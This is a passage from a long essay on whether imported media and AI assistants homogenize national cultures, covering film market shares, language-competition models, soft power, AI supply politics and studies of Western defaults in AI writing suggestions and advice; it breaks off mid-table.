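Imports have a much stronger hold on film. American films had most of the European market in both 2001 and 2025. In 2001, Hollywood took 64% of box-office revenue in the 15 countries of the European Union. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *Asia drives global box office growth while European films hold strong locally* (2026) puts American films at 62% of tickets sold in Europe in 2025, and European films at 31%. The small difference between 64% and 62% means little, because the first figure measures revenue and the second measures tickets in a larger group of countries.

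In Asia, by contrast, national films accounted for 90% of cinema tickets in India in 2025, 76% in Japan and 74% in China. Asian films' share of tickets worldwide rose from 27% in 2019 to 36% in 2025, while the American share fell from 63% to 52%. China's *Ne Zha 2* became the first film from outside the American studios to top the world box office.

Costs help explain why film and music differ. Ferreira and Waldfogel point out that a song costs a fraction of what a film does. Nearly all of a film's cost comes before anyone buys a ticket, so a studio with a large home market can spend more on each film and make it more appealing everywhere. A Finnish band can cover its recording costs from Finnish sales, but a local film may lose so much of its audience to imports that nobody can afford to make it, even though many people would still have liked to see it.

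Imports have not displaced local film in Europe, which produced a record 2,522 films in 2025. But the European Audiovisual Observatory's *FOCUS 2026 World Film Market Trends* (2026) estimates that public support pays for 47% of the cost of European fiction films. In small and medium-sized markets, direct public funding alone covers about half. Governments have spent heavily to prevent displacement, and nobody knows how much local film would survive without that money.

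European works do worse on streaming services than in cinemas. The European Audiovisual Observatory's *TV and SVOD series get more viewing time on SVOD* (2025) covers four large subscription services in nine EU countries from January to September 2024. European works had 25% of viewing time, including 16% for works from EU countries. American works had 61%, according to informitv's *Fiction dominates online video viewing* (2025). Just over half of the EU viewing, or about 9% of the total, went to works from the viewer's own country. Digital TV News' *30% of EU SVOD viewing time* reported that an earlier edition put EU and British works at 30%. That edition used another firm's data, so the two figures do not establish a decline.

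Availability is part of the reason. American works were 33% of the titles on offer in the EU in June 2025 but filled 48% of catalogue places because each appeared in more catalogues, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *US works dominate European VOD availability*. Taste matters too. In seven of the nine countries in the viewing study, people watched EU works less than those works' share of the catalogue would predict.

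The streaming companies also pay for local work. Their share of spending on original European productions rose from 8% in 2020 to 24% in 2024, a rise that Advanced Television (2026) attributes partly to regulation. They commissioned only 14% of the fiction titles in 2024, according to Broadcast's *Netflix, Prime Video, Disney+ and others accounted for 14% of European drama*. In France, where the law requires them to invest, they supplied 21% of the money that streamers and broadcasters put into French films in 2025, up from 8% in 2022.

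A French series that an American company commissions counts as French in all these statistics. British films took 40.5% of tickets in Britain in 2025, but most of that was for films made with foreign investment, such as *Bridget Jones: Mad About the Boy*. Independent British productions took 6.8%. This fits Schiller's claim about institutions better than the claim that imports replace local work, because the work stays local while more of the decisions about what to make move abroad.

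### Local artists working in foreign forms

Counting artists by nationality can also hide how much they borrow from abroad. A French rock and roll band counts as French, and a Swedish singer who performs in English counts as Swedish. Ferreira and Waldfogel raise this objection to their own results and try to test it with an American retail catalogue that lists artists by genre, but they could match only 6.5% of the artists on the French charts. Among the matched artists from outside the United States and Britain, 42% worked mainly in rock and pop and 12% in R&B, which are largely American styles. The catalogue favours artists who are well known abroad, so it probably overstates the borrowing.

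Newer evidence on music suggests that countries share broad forms but differ within them. *The Times They Are A-Changin'* (2026), a study of web searches, found that pop attracted the most interest in most regions, while Latin music stood out in South America and hip-hop and R&B in Africa and North America. *Do Music Preferences Reflect Cultural Values?* compared the sound of popular music from 62 countries and found that national preferences were distinct and aligned with the cultural zones of the World Values Survey. The sociologist Roland Robertson called this kind of local adaptation of shared forms "glocalization".

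A borrowed form affects a local culture more when it restricts more of what people can do with it. A three-minute pop song can be about almost anything, in any language, but a borrowed standard for what makes a letter respectful or an argument convincing leaves less room for local habits.

### What viewers made of *Dallas*

Viewers may not adopt the values in imported programmes, even when most of what they watch is imported. Tamar Liebes and Elihu Katz investigated this in the 1980s with *Dallas*, an American serial about a Texas oil family. For *The Export of Meaning* (1990), they had small groups of friends watch an episode and then discuss it. The groups in Israel were Arabs, Jews from Morocco, recent immigrants from the Soviet Union, and members of kibbutzim. Liebes and Katz also held discussions in Los Angeles and in Japan, where the programme had failed.

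The groups understood the same episode differently. Arab and Moroccan viewers tended to retell the plot in order and dwell on family ties. The Soviet immigrants looked for the message they suspected the producers of planting. Americans and kibbutz members talked more about the characters' psychology and how the programme was made. One Arab group recalled that a wife who left her husband had gone home to her father. In the episode, she had gone to her former lover and his father.

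These discussions are evidence against the idea that a programme gives every viewer the same values. They do not show that *Dallas* had no effect, since someone can condemn the family's morals and still come to want a house like theirs. A change that took years would also not show up in one evening's conversation.

In *Cultural Imperialism* (1991), John Tomlinson objects that supporters of the cultural imperialism thesis treat the presence of American goods as proof of their effect, and that critics who condemn those goods on behalf of a culture seldom explain who authorized them to speak for it. He also argues that much of what people call cultural imperialism is the spread of modern life, including cities, consumer goods and capitalism, which no one country directs. This argument weakens the accusation against the United States but gives no reason to expect societies to stay different.

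### Natural experiments

To measure a programme's effect, researchers need to know what viewers would have thought without it. In a few cases, the timing of a network's expansion or the terrain determined who could receive a broadcast, so researchers can compare people within reach of the signal with people outside it.

In *The Power of TV* (2009), Robert Jensen and Emily Oster followed households in 180 Indian villages from 2001 to 2003, a period in which 21 of the villages got cable television. They compared changes in those villages with changes in the others. Where cable arrived, women became less likely to call wife-beating acceptable and less likely to prefer sons. They also reported more autonomy and had fewer children. Between 45% and 70% of the gap between rural and urban attitudes disappeared within two years.

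In Brazil, the television network Rede Globo reached different areas in different years. In *Soap Operas and Fertility* (2012), Eliana La Ferrara, Alberto Chong and Suzanne Duryea compared its expansion with census records of births. In Globo's soap operas, 72% of the leading female characters under 50 had no children and 21% had one. In areas that received the signal, a woman's chance of giving birth in a given year fell by about half a percentage point, or 5% of the average. The effect was larger for poorer women and women close in age to the main characters.

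These two studies are the best evidence that television can change how people live, and neither is mainly about foreign culture. Globo made its soap operas in Brazil, and the popular serials on Indian cable were largely Indian stories about city families. Television brought the habits of a country's cities to its villages, which made people within the country more alike. The studies also suggest that viewers copy characters they see as similar to themselves. For a Brazilian farm worker, a Portuguese-speaking woman from Rio is a more plausible model than a Texan oil heiress.

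Foreign programmes have had measurable effects too. In *Exposure to Foreign Media and Changes in Cultural Traits* (2010), Anne-Célia Disdier, Keith Head and Thierry Mayer studied the names French parents gave their babies. Names are useful evidence because parents choose them freely, pay nothing for them, and register every one. According to Ferreira and Waldfogel's summary, foreign television moved parents away from traditional names such as Sébastien and toward names such as Dylan and Brenda. But Disdier and colleagues estimated that fewer than 5% of babies would have had a different name without foreign media.

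Foreign media can also drive societies apart. Stefano DellaVigna and colleagues studied Croatian villages near the Serbian border in *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (2014). Only some villages could pick up Serbian public radio, partly because of the terrain. The broadcasts were for listeners in Serbia, and Croats tuned in mainly for nonpolitical content. Yet in villages with reception, extreme nationalists won a larger share of the vote in Croatia's 2007 election, and graffiti insulting Serbs was more common. In a laboratory experiment, hearing Serbian radio also made Croats more hostile to Serbs.

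Croatia and Serbia had been at war in the 1990s, the Croats knew the radio station was Serbian, and some of the programmes were nationalistic, so few imports would provoke a reaction this strong. But the case shows that more foreign media does not always make cultures more similar.

### Which barriers an AI assistant would pass

Decades of imported media did little to make national cultures converge. In *Cosmopolitan Communications* (2009), Pippa Norris and Ronald Inglehart attribute this to a series of "firewalls" between foreign media and a society's values. Some countries import little, and some governments censor what comes in. Many people have been too poor to have regular access to foreign media, and those who do see it interpret it through values they have already learned from family and community.

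An AI assistant does not automatically get past the first of these, because a country can refuse to import it. But a country loses more by refusing an assistant than by refusing films, because people also use assistants for work. Building a domestic alternative is closer to making a film than to recording a song, because most of the money is spent before anyone uses it. Quotas would also be hard to adapt. A radio station can play 40% French songs, but it is unclear what it would mean for 40% of an assistant's answers to be French.

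Censorship would weaken but not disappear. Censors can watch a film before its release and cut a scene, but they can't review all of an assistant's answers in advance, because it writes a new one for each user in private. A government can still block the service or make the supplier filter certain subjects. Filtering works better against a forbidden topic than against a habit of phrasing or advice that seems harmless each time.

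People who can't afford a phone, an internet connection or a subscription still can't use an AI assistant. For those who can, an assistant that speaks the local language removes the language barrier that has long protected small cultures. Finland's music charts are full of Finns partly because few foreigners sing in Finnish, but an assistant made in any country can write in Finnish.

People's own values are the hardest barrier for foreign influence to pass. Viewers of *Dallas* could see that it was about rich Texans and judge it accordingly. When a woman in Helsinki asks an assistant to help her answer her mother-in-law, it writes about the woman's own family in her own language, with no foreign characters to remind her where the advice might come from. In that respect it is more like the Brazilian soap operas than *Dallas*. It may also provoke less hostility than Serbian radio did, because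 its origin is less noticeable.

Someone using an AI assistant has one defence that a television viewer lacked. If she notices that the assistant has misunderstood her family, she can tell it so and ask for something else.

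## Economic incentives and national attraction

A viewer who disliked *Dallas* could easily change the channel. It is harder to ignore a foreign language that employers ask for, or a foreign technical standard that customers already use. Parents speak the language of the capital to their children because the secondary school teaches in it. A nurse learns German before moving to Munich, and a manufacturer builds everything to the rules of its largest market because a second production line would be unprofitable. Nobody forces these people to change, and most of them probably gain from it.

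The gain from switching often grows with the number of people who have already switched. Each new speaker makes a language slightly more useful to the next potential learner, so a small advantage can grow.

### When one language replaces another

Abrams and Strogatz (2003), in *Modelling the dynamics of language death*, put this process into an equation. Everyone in their model speaks one of two languages, X or Y. People switch at rates that depend on how many speakers each language has and what it offers them:

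$$\frac{dx}{dt} = (1-x)\,s\,x^{a} - x\,(1-s)\,(1-x)^{a}$$

Here $x$ is the share of the population that speaks X. The status of X, $s$, runs from 0 to 1 and represents the social and economic opportunities open to its speakers, and Y has status $1-s$. The exponent $a$ sets how strongly people respond to the share of the population that speaks a language. The first term is the flow of Y speakers into X, since they make up $1-x$ of the population and each switches at the rate $s\,x^{a}$. The second term is the flow of X speakers into Y.

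The two flows balance when nobody speaks X, when everybody does, and at one share in between. Dividing both flows by $x(1-x)$ and rearranging gives that share:

$$\frac{x}{1-x} = \left(\frac{1-s}{s}\right)^{1/(a-1)}$$

Abrams and Strogatz fitted the equation to records of endangered languages in 42 regions of Peru, Bolivia, Scotland, Wales, Ireland and Alsace-Lorraine. The exponent averaged 1.31, with a standard deviation of 0.25. If X has a status of 0.6, the right-hand side is about 0.27, which makes $x$ about 0.21. X therefore replaces Y completely if more than about 21% of people speak it at the start, and disappears if fewer do. At a status of 0.7, the threshold is only 6%.

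These thresholds are rough because they depend heavily on the exponent $a$. Raising $a$ by one standard deviation increases the 21% threshold to 33%, and lowering it by one reduces the threshold to about 0.1%. The prediction that one language must die is less sensitive to $a$. *Modeling the life and death of competing languages* (2017), a review of this research, notes that both languages can survive only if $a$ is below 1, and the fitted value is well above that.

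Quechua still has many speakers in Huánuco, Peru, but its low status is pushing families rapidly toward Spanish, and Abrams and Strogatz note that some children there cannot talk to their grandparents. They suggest that in most bilingual countries the two groups lived apart until recently, so their languages have only just begun to compete. They also think policy can slow a language's decline, as in Quebec, where laws, schooling and advertising raised the status of French. When they added such a policy to the equation, letting a government adjust a language's status in response to its decline, both languages survived.

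### People who speak both

The equation leaves out bilinguals, such as someone who speaks Spanish at work and Quechua at home. *Interlinguistic similarity and language death dynamics* (Mira and Paredes, 2005) adds them, and a number $k$ between 0 and 1. When a speaker of only one language dies, $k$ is the chance that a bilingual takes their place, rather than someone who speaks only the other language. Mira and Paredes treat $k$ as a measure of how similar the two languages are, since similar languages are easier to combine.

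In *Importance of interlinguistic similarity and stable bilingualism when two languages compete*, Mira, Seoane and Nieto (2010) then ran this model from 10,000 starting populations for each of several hundred combinations of status and similarity. A lasting bilingual group appeared only when $k$ was above about 0.35. Near the boundaries between outcomes, a tiny difference in the starting population could change the result. In one case where 15% of people spoke only Y, Y survived if 83% spoke only X but died out if 84% did.

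The paper's own example, Galician, is less encouraging than the general result. Galician and Castilian Spanish are very similar (fitted $k$ = 0.80), but Galician's status is only 0.26. In the model, Galician eventually dies out, though so slowly that about half of Galicia's people would still speak both languages at the end of this century.

Whether a language survives may depend as much on how bilinguals use their two languages as on how many bilinguals there are. Louf, Sánchez and Ramasco (2021), in *Capturing the diversity of multilingual societies*, mapped the languages of Twitter users in 16 countries and regions. In Belgium, a clear boundary separated French and Dutch speakers, with bilinguals clustered around it. In Catalonia, people who used Catalan, Spanish or both lived in the same areas. Earlier models could not produce both patterns, so Louf and colleagues included bilinguals'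 language preference in their model. In one run, the less prestigious language lost all its monolingual speakers but survived because bilinguals slightly preferred it.

In simulations by Louf and colleagues, making the other language easier to learn helped both languages survive in a population where everyone mixes. In a simulated Belgium, it could have the opposite effect. Bilinguals spread beyond the border that had protected each language, and one language then died unless learning was easy enough. A temporary change in incentives can also have permanent effects. When Louf and colleagues gradually made learning easier and then returned it to its original difficulty, a border formed again, but in the countryside instead of around Brussels.

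An AI assistant that translates well changes the incentives in these models. A Finnish engineer who can sell to American customers in Finnish has less to gain from English, which lowers the status of English in the equation. A Quechua speaker whose assistant works better in Spanish has one more reason to switch to Spanish. So AI assistants could protect the languages that AI companies support well and speed the loss of those they neglect.

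All these models treat a language as a fixed thing that people either keep or give up. They can't represent a society that keeps its language but uses it differently, for example by writing letters in Finnish that follow American conventions.

### Attraction without payment

The family that turns to Spanish for work has an economic motive. The political scientist Joseph Nye described a different one, attraction, when he introduced the idea of soft power in 1990. Soft power is a country's ability to get others to want what it wants because they are drawn to its culture, ideals or conduct. In a 2004 passage that the economist Rose quotes, Nye says soft power works through a currency that is "not force, not money". He also thought attraction often leads to acquiescence. If he is right, a dominant power in a tolerant order could influence other countries' decisions without offering or threatening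 anything.

The best evidence that a country's popularity has effects abroad is about trade. *Like Me, Buy Me* (Rose, 2016) uses annual BBC surveys from 2006 to 2013, which asked people in up to 46 countries whether each of up to 17 countries had a mainly positive or negative influence in the world. It adds the answers to a gravity model of exports, like the one economists use for music. A 1% net rise in how positively people saw a country's influence went with about 0.8% more exports from that country to theirs.

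Rose (2019), in *Agent Orange*, repeated the exercise with approval of a country's leaders and found an effect on exports of about two thirds of a percent per percentage point of approval. Foreign approval of American leadership fell by more than 20 percentage points between 2016 and 2017, and Rose estimates conservatively that this cost the United States at least $3 billion in exports. Multiplying the fall by his average effect would give a loss of about 13%, or well over $100 billion. The two figures are so far apart that the direction of the effect is more believable than its size. Some of the correlation may also arise because people come to like countries they trade with.

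America's popularity has affected other governments' decisions too, at least on subjects that voters care about. Benjamin Goldsmith and Yusaku Horiuchi, in *In Search of Soft Power* (2012), compared public opinion of American foreign policy in 58 countries with what their governments did in 2003. Opinion had a large effect on whether a government sent troops to Iraq, but only a small effect on its votes in the UN General Assembly, which few citizens follow. These results concern policy toward the United States and are little evidence of whether a country that likes America will copy its institutions.

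People can like a country's products and dislike its politics. In a 2021 Pew Research Center survey of 16 advanced economies, around seven in ten people rated American technology and entertainment as above average or the best, but only 17% thought American democracy was a good example for other countries. About half of respondents in Pew's spring 2025 survey of 24 countries had a favourable view of the United States, and about a third had confidence in its president.

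These polls are evidence against the idea that admiring a country's technology makes people admire the country, though they cannot rule out a slower effect in which people adopt values they would not call American. A dominant AI power therefore does not need to be popular. A hospital in a country that dislikes the United States may still buy an American diagnostic system because it is the best on sale, and will then find it hard to give up, whatever its staff think of the US government.

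### Who supplies AI at the end of 2026

American companies make the strongest AI models available to the public. Most of these are closed, which means customers send their questions over the internet to computers that the supplier controls. The best open-weight models are Chinese and lag the American leaders by some months. Anyone with enough computing power can run a copy of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

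The difference between closed and open-weight models matters more for a country's independence than for the quality of the answers. The supplier of a closed model can change it, raise its price or withdraw it from a customer overnight. Nobody can recall an open-weight model that a ministry has downloaded, but the ministry still needs chips to run it, and its copy will become outdated if the developer stops publishing new ones.

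Suppliers of closed models also choose their customers. Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee on behalf of Anthropic that the company bars access from regions such as China. Since September 2025 it has also barred companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned from those regions, so a firm in Singapore could lose access if most of its shares are held by owners based in China.

The US government's order of June 2026, which led Anthropic to shut down two models worldwide, was similarly broad, covering any foreign national "whether inside or outside the United States", according to The Business Times' *Anthropic pulls its most advanced AI models* (2026). Deccan Chronicle's *US Orders Anthropic To Halt Foreign Access* (2026) adds that the government gave no specific details of its security concern. Anthropic believed someone had found a way around the safeguards on one of the models.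 Two weeks later, the government let the company supply the other model to some "trusted" American firms, as South China Morning Post's *US eases ban on AI model Mythos feared to aid cyberattacks* (2026) reported. After such an order, some American customers may therefore regain access before foreign ones.

The US government wants more countries to buy American AI. Its export programme drew 78 applications from industry, three times as many as officials expected, according to *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). A Commerce Department official called the competition with China a race that America has to win. After choosing its first 33 groups of companies, the department planned to take applications from 30 November for help with particular sales abroad, according to Sina's *美国启动AI出口计划 邀请企业提交海外销售方案* (2026). That help is conditional, according to EconoTimes'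 *Trump Administration Plans to Name Nvidia* (2026).

Through a separate effort, Pax Silica, the State Department brings allied countries together to cooperate on AI and its supply chain. *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (Combs, 2026) described its expansion in June. By August the department had started a programme to speed up trade in AI-related goods with allies, according to *US Aims to Boost Trade of AI-Related Goods With Allies* (PYMNTS, 2026). In November the United States and eight partners agreed to protect AI technologies and supply networks from risks involving China, as *United States Joins Eight Partners in AI Safeguard Accord* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported. A government that joins such arrangements gets easier access to American technology but may find it harder to buy Chinese technology.

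Many governments would want AI even without these efforts. Developing countries hope it will let them skip whole stages of technological development, according to The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026). *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* lists three reasons people give for widening access: economic growth, helping poorer countries control their own technology, and advancing the geopolitical aims of the country that shares. The last two can conflict, because a country gains control of its technology by depending less on its supplier, which reduces the supplier's influence.

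### Amodei's coalition of democracies

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has proposed using access to AI to build an alliance. In his essay *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he suggested that a coalition of democracies gain a lead in powerful AI by securing its supply chain and denying chips to adversaries. The coalition would use this lead to achieve military superiority (the "stick") and would offer a share of AI's benefits (the "carrot") to more and more countries in exchange for supporting its strategy to promote democracy. In his view, even adversaries would eventually be better off accepting this offer than continuing to compete. Amodei called this an "entente", a term the RAND Corporation also uses, according to Tegmark.

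Amodei's reasons concern war and repression. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he warned that AI could let an autocracy watch all its citizens and perhaps dominate other countries. He argued that a democratic coalition that led in AI could contain such governments. He also rejected the argument that America wins by spreading its technology everywhere, at least as a reason to sell chips to China. He raised the possibility, without committing himself to it, that democracy will be the only acceptable form of government once AI is powerful enough.

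Amodei made his fullest statement in June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. It proposes a coalition whose members would share chips and the economic benefits of AI, defend one another, and coordinate their safety rules. In return, they would have to reject AI-powered repression and adopt safeguards for civil liberties. The coalition would begin with democracies and later admit other countries that meet its standards. Membership should be "as attractive as possible—and the costs of remaining outside it clear". Each nation would keep "full authority over its own affairs".

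The requirements for membership have changed since 2024, when a country had to support the promotion of democracy. Offering membership on that condition is close to the kind of incentive that Rawls thought liberal governments should not offer. The June standards are mainly about how governments use AI. Kazanistan, Rawls's invented decent society, already respects basic human rights and could perhaps accept limits on surveillance without holding competitive elections. Whether it could join would depend on how the founding democracies wrote the standards, and Kazanistan would have no part in writing them.

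Five days after the order that cut off Anthropic's foreign customers, Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind proposed a US-led AI coalition to leaders at the G7 summit. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* that Canada supported the idea and that nobody made a binding commitment.

### When an offer becomes pressure

Suppose the dominant power is Kazanistan's only supplier of advanced AI and proposes to continue the service if Kazanistan opens its reserved offices to believers of every faith. Kazanistan is free to refuse, but its government considers the proposal a threat, even though the dominant power calls it an offer.

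Philosophers usually settle this kind of dispute by asking what would happen otherwise. Robert Nozick argued in *Coercion* (1969) that a proposal is an offer if it leaves the other side better off than they would be in the normal course of events, and a threat if refusing it would leave them worse off than that. By this test, attaching the condition to a first sale is an offer, because Kazanistan is no worse off if it refuses. Attaching it to the renewal of a service that Kazanistan's schools and hospitals have used for years is a threat, provided Kazanistan could normally expect to renew.

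Nozick saw that the normal course of events may itself be unjust. If a master beats a slave every day and proposes to skip a beating in return for a favour, the slave is better off than on an ordinary day, but the master was never entitled to beat anyone. So the answer for a first sale also depends on whether countries have some claim to advanced AI. Most people think a company may refuse to sell its software, but they might think differently about a system that designs the only treatment for an epidemic.

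As a country comes to depend on a supplier's AI, it may accept conditions it would once have rejected. Suppose that AI adds 4% to Kazanistan's national income. Before the first contract, refusing would cost the country that 4%, so its government will reject any condition it considers worse than a 4% loss. After ten years, the ministries have stopped training the teachers and clerks whose work the AI does, and losing it would cost another 3% while they rebuild. Refusing would now cost 7%, so the government may accept a condition it considers as bad as a 6% loss.

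A second supplier greatly weakens this pressure. If Kazanistan could run an open-weight model that added 3% to its income, and switching to it cost 1%, then refusing the condition would cost only 2%. The Chinese models may therefore do more than any rule against coercion to protect the independence of customers of American AI, including those who never use a Chinese model. Kazanistan would still rely on a foreign system, but neither supplier could dictate terms as easily.

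It matters whether the dominant power helped create the lack of alternatives to its AI. David Zimmerman argued in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981) that an offer is coercive when the person making it actively prevents the other side from having a better option. A company that became the only supplier by making the best product has not done this, but a government does it if it persuades its allies not to sell chips to Kazanistan and then offers Kazanistan AI on conditions.

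Amodei's coalition combines incentives to join with possible penalties for staying out. Sharing medicine, cheap computing and safety expertise with members makes joining more attractive without taking anything from other countries. In his June essay, Amodei also proposes denying the AI supply chain to countries outside the coalition, although the essay's more detailed principles mention only adversaries. The coalition can plausibly claim self-defence if it refuses chips to a hostile military power, but if it refuses them to a peaceful country that won't accept its standards, it is partly responsible for that country's weak position.

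*Coercive Cooperation* draws on a related distinction by the strategist Thomas Schelling, between threatening to punish someone and warning them about what will happen anyway. A neutral economist who says "Countries without advanced AI will fall behind" is giving a warning, but a government that decides which countries get AI chips comes closer to making a threat when it says the same thing.

A dependent government may hold back for fear of losing the service, even if no one has threatened or warned it. Kazanistan can guard against this by keeping some teachers trained to work without the system, testing an open-weight substitute each year, and insisting on a long notice period in its contract. All three cost money every year, even when nothing goes wrong, so a neighbour that skips them can charge lower taxes.

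## How AI assistants carry one culture's habits into another's writing and advice

A country that imports an AI system also imports its defaults, even if nobody means to export them. Suppose an office worker in Pune wants two weeks off and starts an email to her boss. The developer of the model in her email program trained it on a huge body of text, then on sample answers and ratings of the model's own answers. This training gave the model a usual way of asking for leave. It suggests the next few words and she accepts them with one key, so the model has written part of the email her boss receives.

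Any of these steps could go differently. The training text may include plenty of Indian office emails, or the raters may have rewarded the formality an Indian manager expects. The model may infer from her first line that she is in India. She may ignore the suggestion, or accept it and rewrite it before sending anything.

### From training text to a default

Developers train a model in stages. In pretraining, it learns to predict the next word in text from across the internet. In post-training, it learns from smaller collections of instructions paired with good answers, worked solutions to hard problems, and answers that people or other AI models have rated.

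In *The Culture Funnel*, Sahu, Mofakhami and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to tag cultural content, such as festivals, customs or national opinions, in 5.6 million samples from public datasets covering each stage of training. The model tagged 65% of the pretraining samples, but only 12% of the instructions, 18% of the prompts with rated answers and 0.8% of the reasoning problems. Subject matter explains part of the drop, since maths alone makes up two fifths of the instruction collection.

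For the later training stages, Sahu and colleagues tagged only the prompts, not the answers, so "Write a polite email to my manager" would count as having no cultural content. But any answer must be polite in some particular way, and a model trained on thousands of such answers learns which way is usual. Post-training may therefore teach more culture than these figures measure.

It is harder to tell how much human feedback contributes. *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) suggests that raters come mostly from English-speaking, individualist societies and may prefer answers that stress personal choice. This is plausible, but the paper does not test it. *LLMs and Cultural Values* (2025) says it is unclear whether models' American leanings come from the training text or from later tuning by American companies.

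A country can appear often in a model's training data without its habits becoming the model's default. India was the most common location in the cultural samples from both the pretraining and the instruction data, probably in part because Sahu and colleagues drew equal numbers of documents from most languages, and India has many languages. Yet the clearest demonstration of a Western default comes from an experiment with Indian writers.

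### Indian and American writers with the same autocomplete

Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2025), in *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, recruited 60 Indians and 58 Americans who had lived in their own country since birth. They found them through Prolific, a website that pays people to join studies. Each participant wrote at least 50 words in English for four tasks: describing a favourite food, a favourite celebrity or public figure, and a favourite festival or holiday, and emailing a boss to ask for two weeks' leave. Thirty-six of the Indians and 29 of the Americans, chosen at random, saw suggestions of up to ten words from OpenAI's GPT-4o whenever they paused. The others wrote without help.

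The model had the subject of each essay but not the writer's country. Its first suggestion was always pizza or sushi for a food and Christmas for a festival. The first celebrity it suggested to Indians was almost always Western, and never the person they ended up writing about. But once a writer's words made an Indian setting clear, the model suggested Indian things.

People accepted only 12.3% of the 12,015 suggestions they saw. But each accepted suggestion could supply several words, so the model wrote 53% of the average Indian essay and 42% of the average American one. Indians had a good reason to accept suggestions, because they cut the average time per task from 278 seconds to 180.

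Agarwal and colleagues used another AI model to turn each essay into a list of numbers representing its content and style, then calculated how similar the lists were. The average similarity between an Indian's essay and an American's on the same subject rose from 0.48 without AI to 0.54 with it, on a scale where a perfect match scores 1. Essays by writers from the same country also became more alike, but by less. Some of the rise therefore comes from everyone writing more like everyone else, which does not necessarily make two societies harder to tell apart.

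A second test comes closer to measuring cultural homogenization. Agarwal and colleagues trained a simple statistical classifier to guess from an essay whether its author was Indian or American. It was right 90.6% of the time when people wrote alone and 83.5% of the time when they had AI suggestions. Like the fixation index, the classifier's accuracy measures how strongly people's behavior is associated with their country, and that association was weaker when people had suggestions.

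The classifier's accuracy fell much further on the emails, which mention no national dishes or festivals, dropping from 82.9% to 60%. Always guessing the larger of the two groups would have scored about 55%, so the classifier could barely tell which country people came from when they wrote their emails with AI.

AI suggestions moved Indians' writing toward Americans' more than they moved Americans' writing toward Indians'. Agarwal and colleagues compared Indians who had suggestions with Americans who wrote alone, and Americans who had suggestions with Indians who wrote alone. Similarity was higher than when neither group had AI, by 0.22 standard deviations in the first comparison and 0.12 in the second, both small effects. Indians also used more of the model's text, which may account for some of the difference.

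An Indian who wrote about Diwali without AI suggestions described worshipping the goddess Laxmi with the family and lighting the house with earthen lamps. Another, who had suggestions, also mentioned lamps and fireworks but filled out the essay with family gatherings, gifts and "happiness and warmth". Descriptions of biryani written with suggestions left out its regional style and side dishes and called it rich and aromatic. Better grammar does not explain why the essays became more alike, because errors fell by similar amounts in both groups.

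There is much less evidence that the suggestions changed what people liked. None of the 24 Indians who wrote alone chose sushi as their favourite food, compared with three of the 36 who had suggestions. The share who chose Christmas was almost the same in both groups, at 12.5% without suggestions and 13.9% with them. The share who chose an Indian public figure was 54% without suggestions and 44% with them. Differences of this size could easily arise by chance in such small groups.

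The experiment has other limits. The Indian participants were online workers writing in English, and 85% of them had degrees. They were probably already closer to American habits than most Indians, so the suggestions may have had less room to change their writing. The tests of similarity treat thousands of pairs of essays as independent, although only 118 people wrote all the essays, which makes the results look more certain than they are. GPT-4o is also several generations old, and later models may infer a writer's country sooner. But without information about the writer, a newer model will also fall back on some default.

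### When wording converges but ideas do not

Two people can use the same phrases to make opposite points. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) argues that research on AI and homogenization has mostly failed to separate wording from ideas. The study examines computer code, where the two are easier to separate. It covers 61,565 programs that people submitted between 2019 and mid-2026 to 285 contests on Kaggle, where contestants compete to solve the same data problem.

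Burtch's first example is the "seed", an arbitrary number that programs using chance often set so that someone else can repeat the calculation exactly. Many programmers pick 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. When ChatGPT came out, about 42% of the programs that set a seed used that number, and by May 2026, 92% did.

Burtch then measured the distance between programs in each contest, both in their literal text and in what the code was trying to do. The average textual distance was steady at about 0.78 before ChatGPT and shrank by about 0.0017 a month afterwards, while the distance in approach showed no significant change. Convergence was strongest in variable names and in routine code for loading data and drawing charts. The choice of machine-learning algorithm stayed as varied as before. Contestants who had been competing since before ChatGPT showed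 the same pattern, so newcomers who relied on AI do not fully explain it.

Burtch's explanation is that people make some choices themselves and leave others to the assistant. A contestant, for example, tells the assistant which algorithm to use but lets it name the variables. The choices left to the assistant converge on the model's defaults, while the rest remain diverse. Burtch also cites a randomized trial in which ChatGPT polished students' solutions without narrowing the range of their ideas.

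The result for approach is weaker than that for wording. The uncertainty around the trend in approach includes a decline as steep as the one Burtch found in wording, so the data do not rule out convergence. Approaches were also somewhat more alike in contests where more of the code looked AI-written, though the difference was about half as large as it was for wording. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals have missed, an incentive few people have when they write a request for leave.

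If Burtch is right about delegation, AI's effect on values depends on what people ask it to do. A woman who knows what she wants to tell her mother-in-law and asks for help with the phrasing keeps her own view, even if her sentences sound like everyone else's. If she asks what she should do about her mother-in-law, she delegates part of the decision and may adopt the model's default approach.

Manners are a difficult case because the wording is often what matters. Everyone in the Indian and American experiment had to ask for the same two weeks, so the emails could differ only in the reasons people gave and the way they asked. Agarwal and colleagues warn that Western suggestions may encourage a direct, informal tone where superiors expect formal language as a sign of respect. In such a workplace, an informal tone changes the message, and dropping an honorific, unlike choosing 42 as a seed,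 may offend the reader.

### What assistants advise

In early 2026, Jeripity Venkata studied the kind of request that delegates most to an AI by putting ten dilemmas to three models: Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. In one, a newly married woman's husband and both families expect her to give up her career. In others, a family is arranging a marriage its child does not want, or an eldest child has a job offer abroad while ageing parents need help. Each dilemma ended with the question "What should I do?"

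The prompts represented users from ten countries. For every country except the United States, Jeripity Venkata wrote them in the local language alone, in the local language with a sentence naming the country, and in English with the same sentence. Two other AI models scored each of the 840 answers from 1 (strongly group-oriented advice) to 5 (strongly individualist). Answers to the American prompts, which were in English and didn't name a country, averaged 4.23. The table shows the averages for six other countries.

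| Country | Local language only | Local language, country named | English, country named |
|---|---|---|---|
| India (Hindi) | 3.15 | 2.93 | 3.05 |
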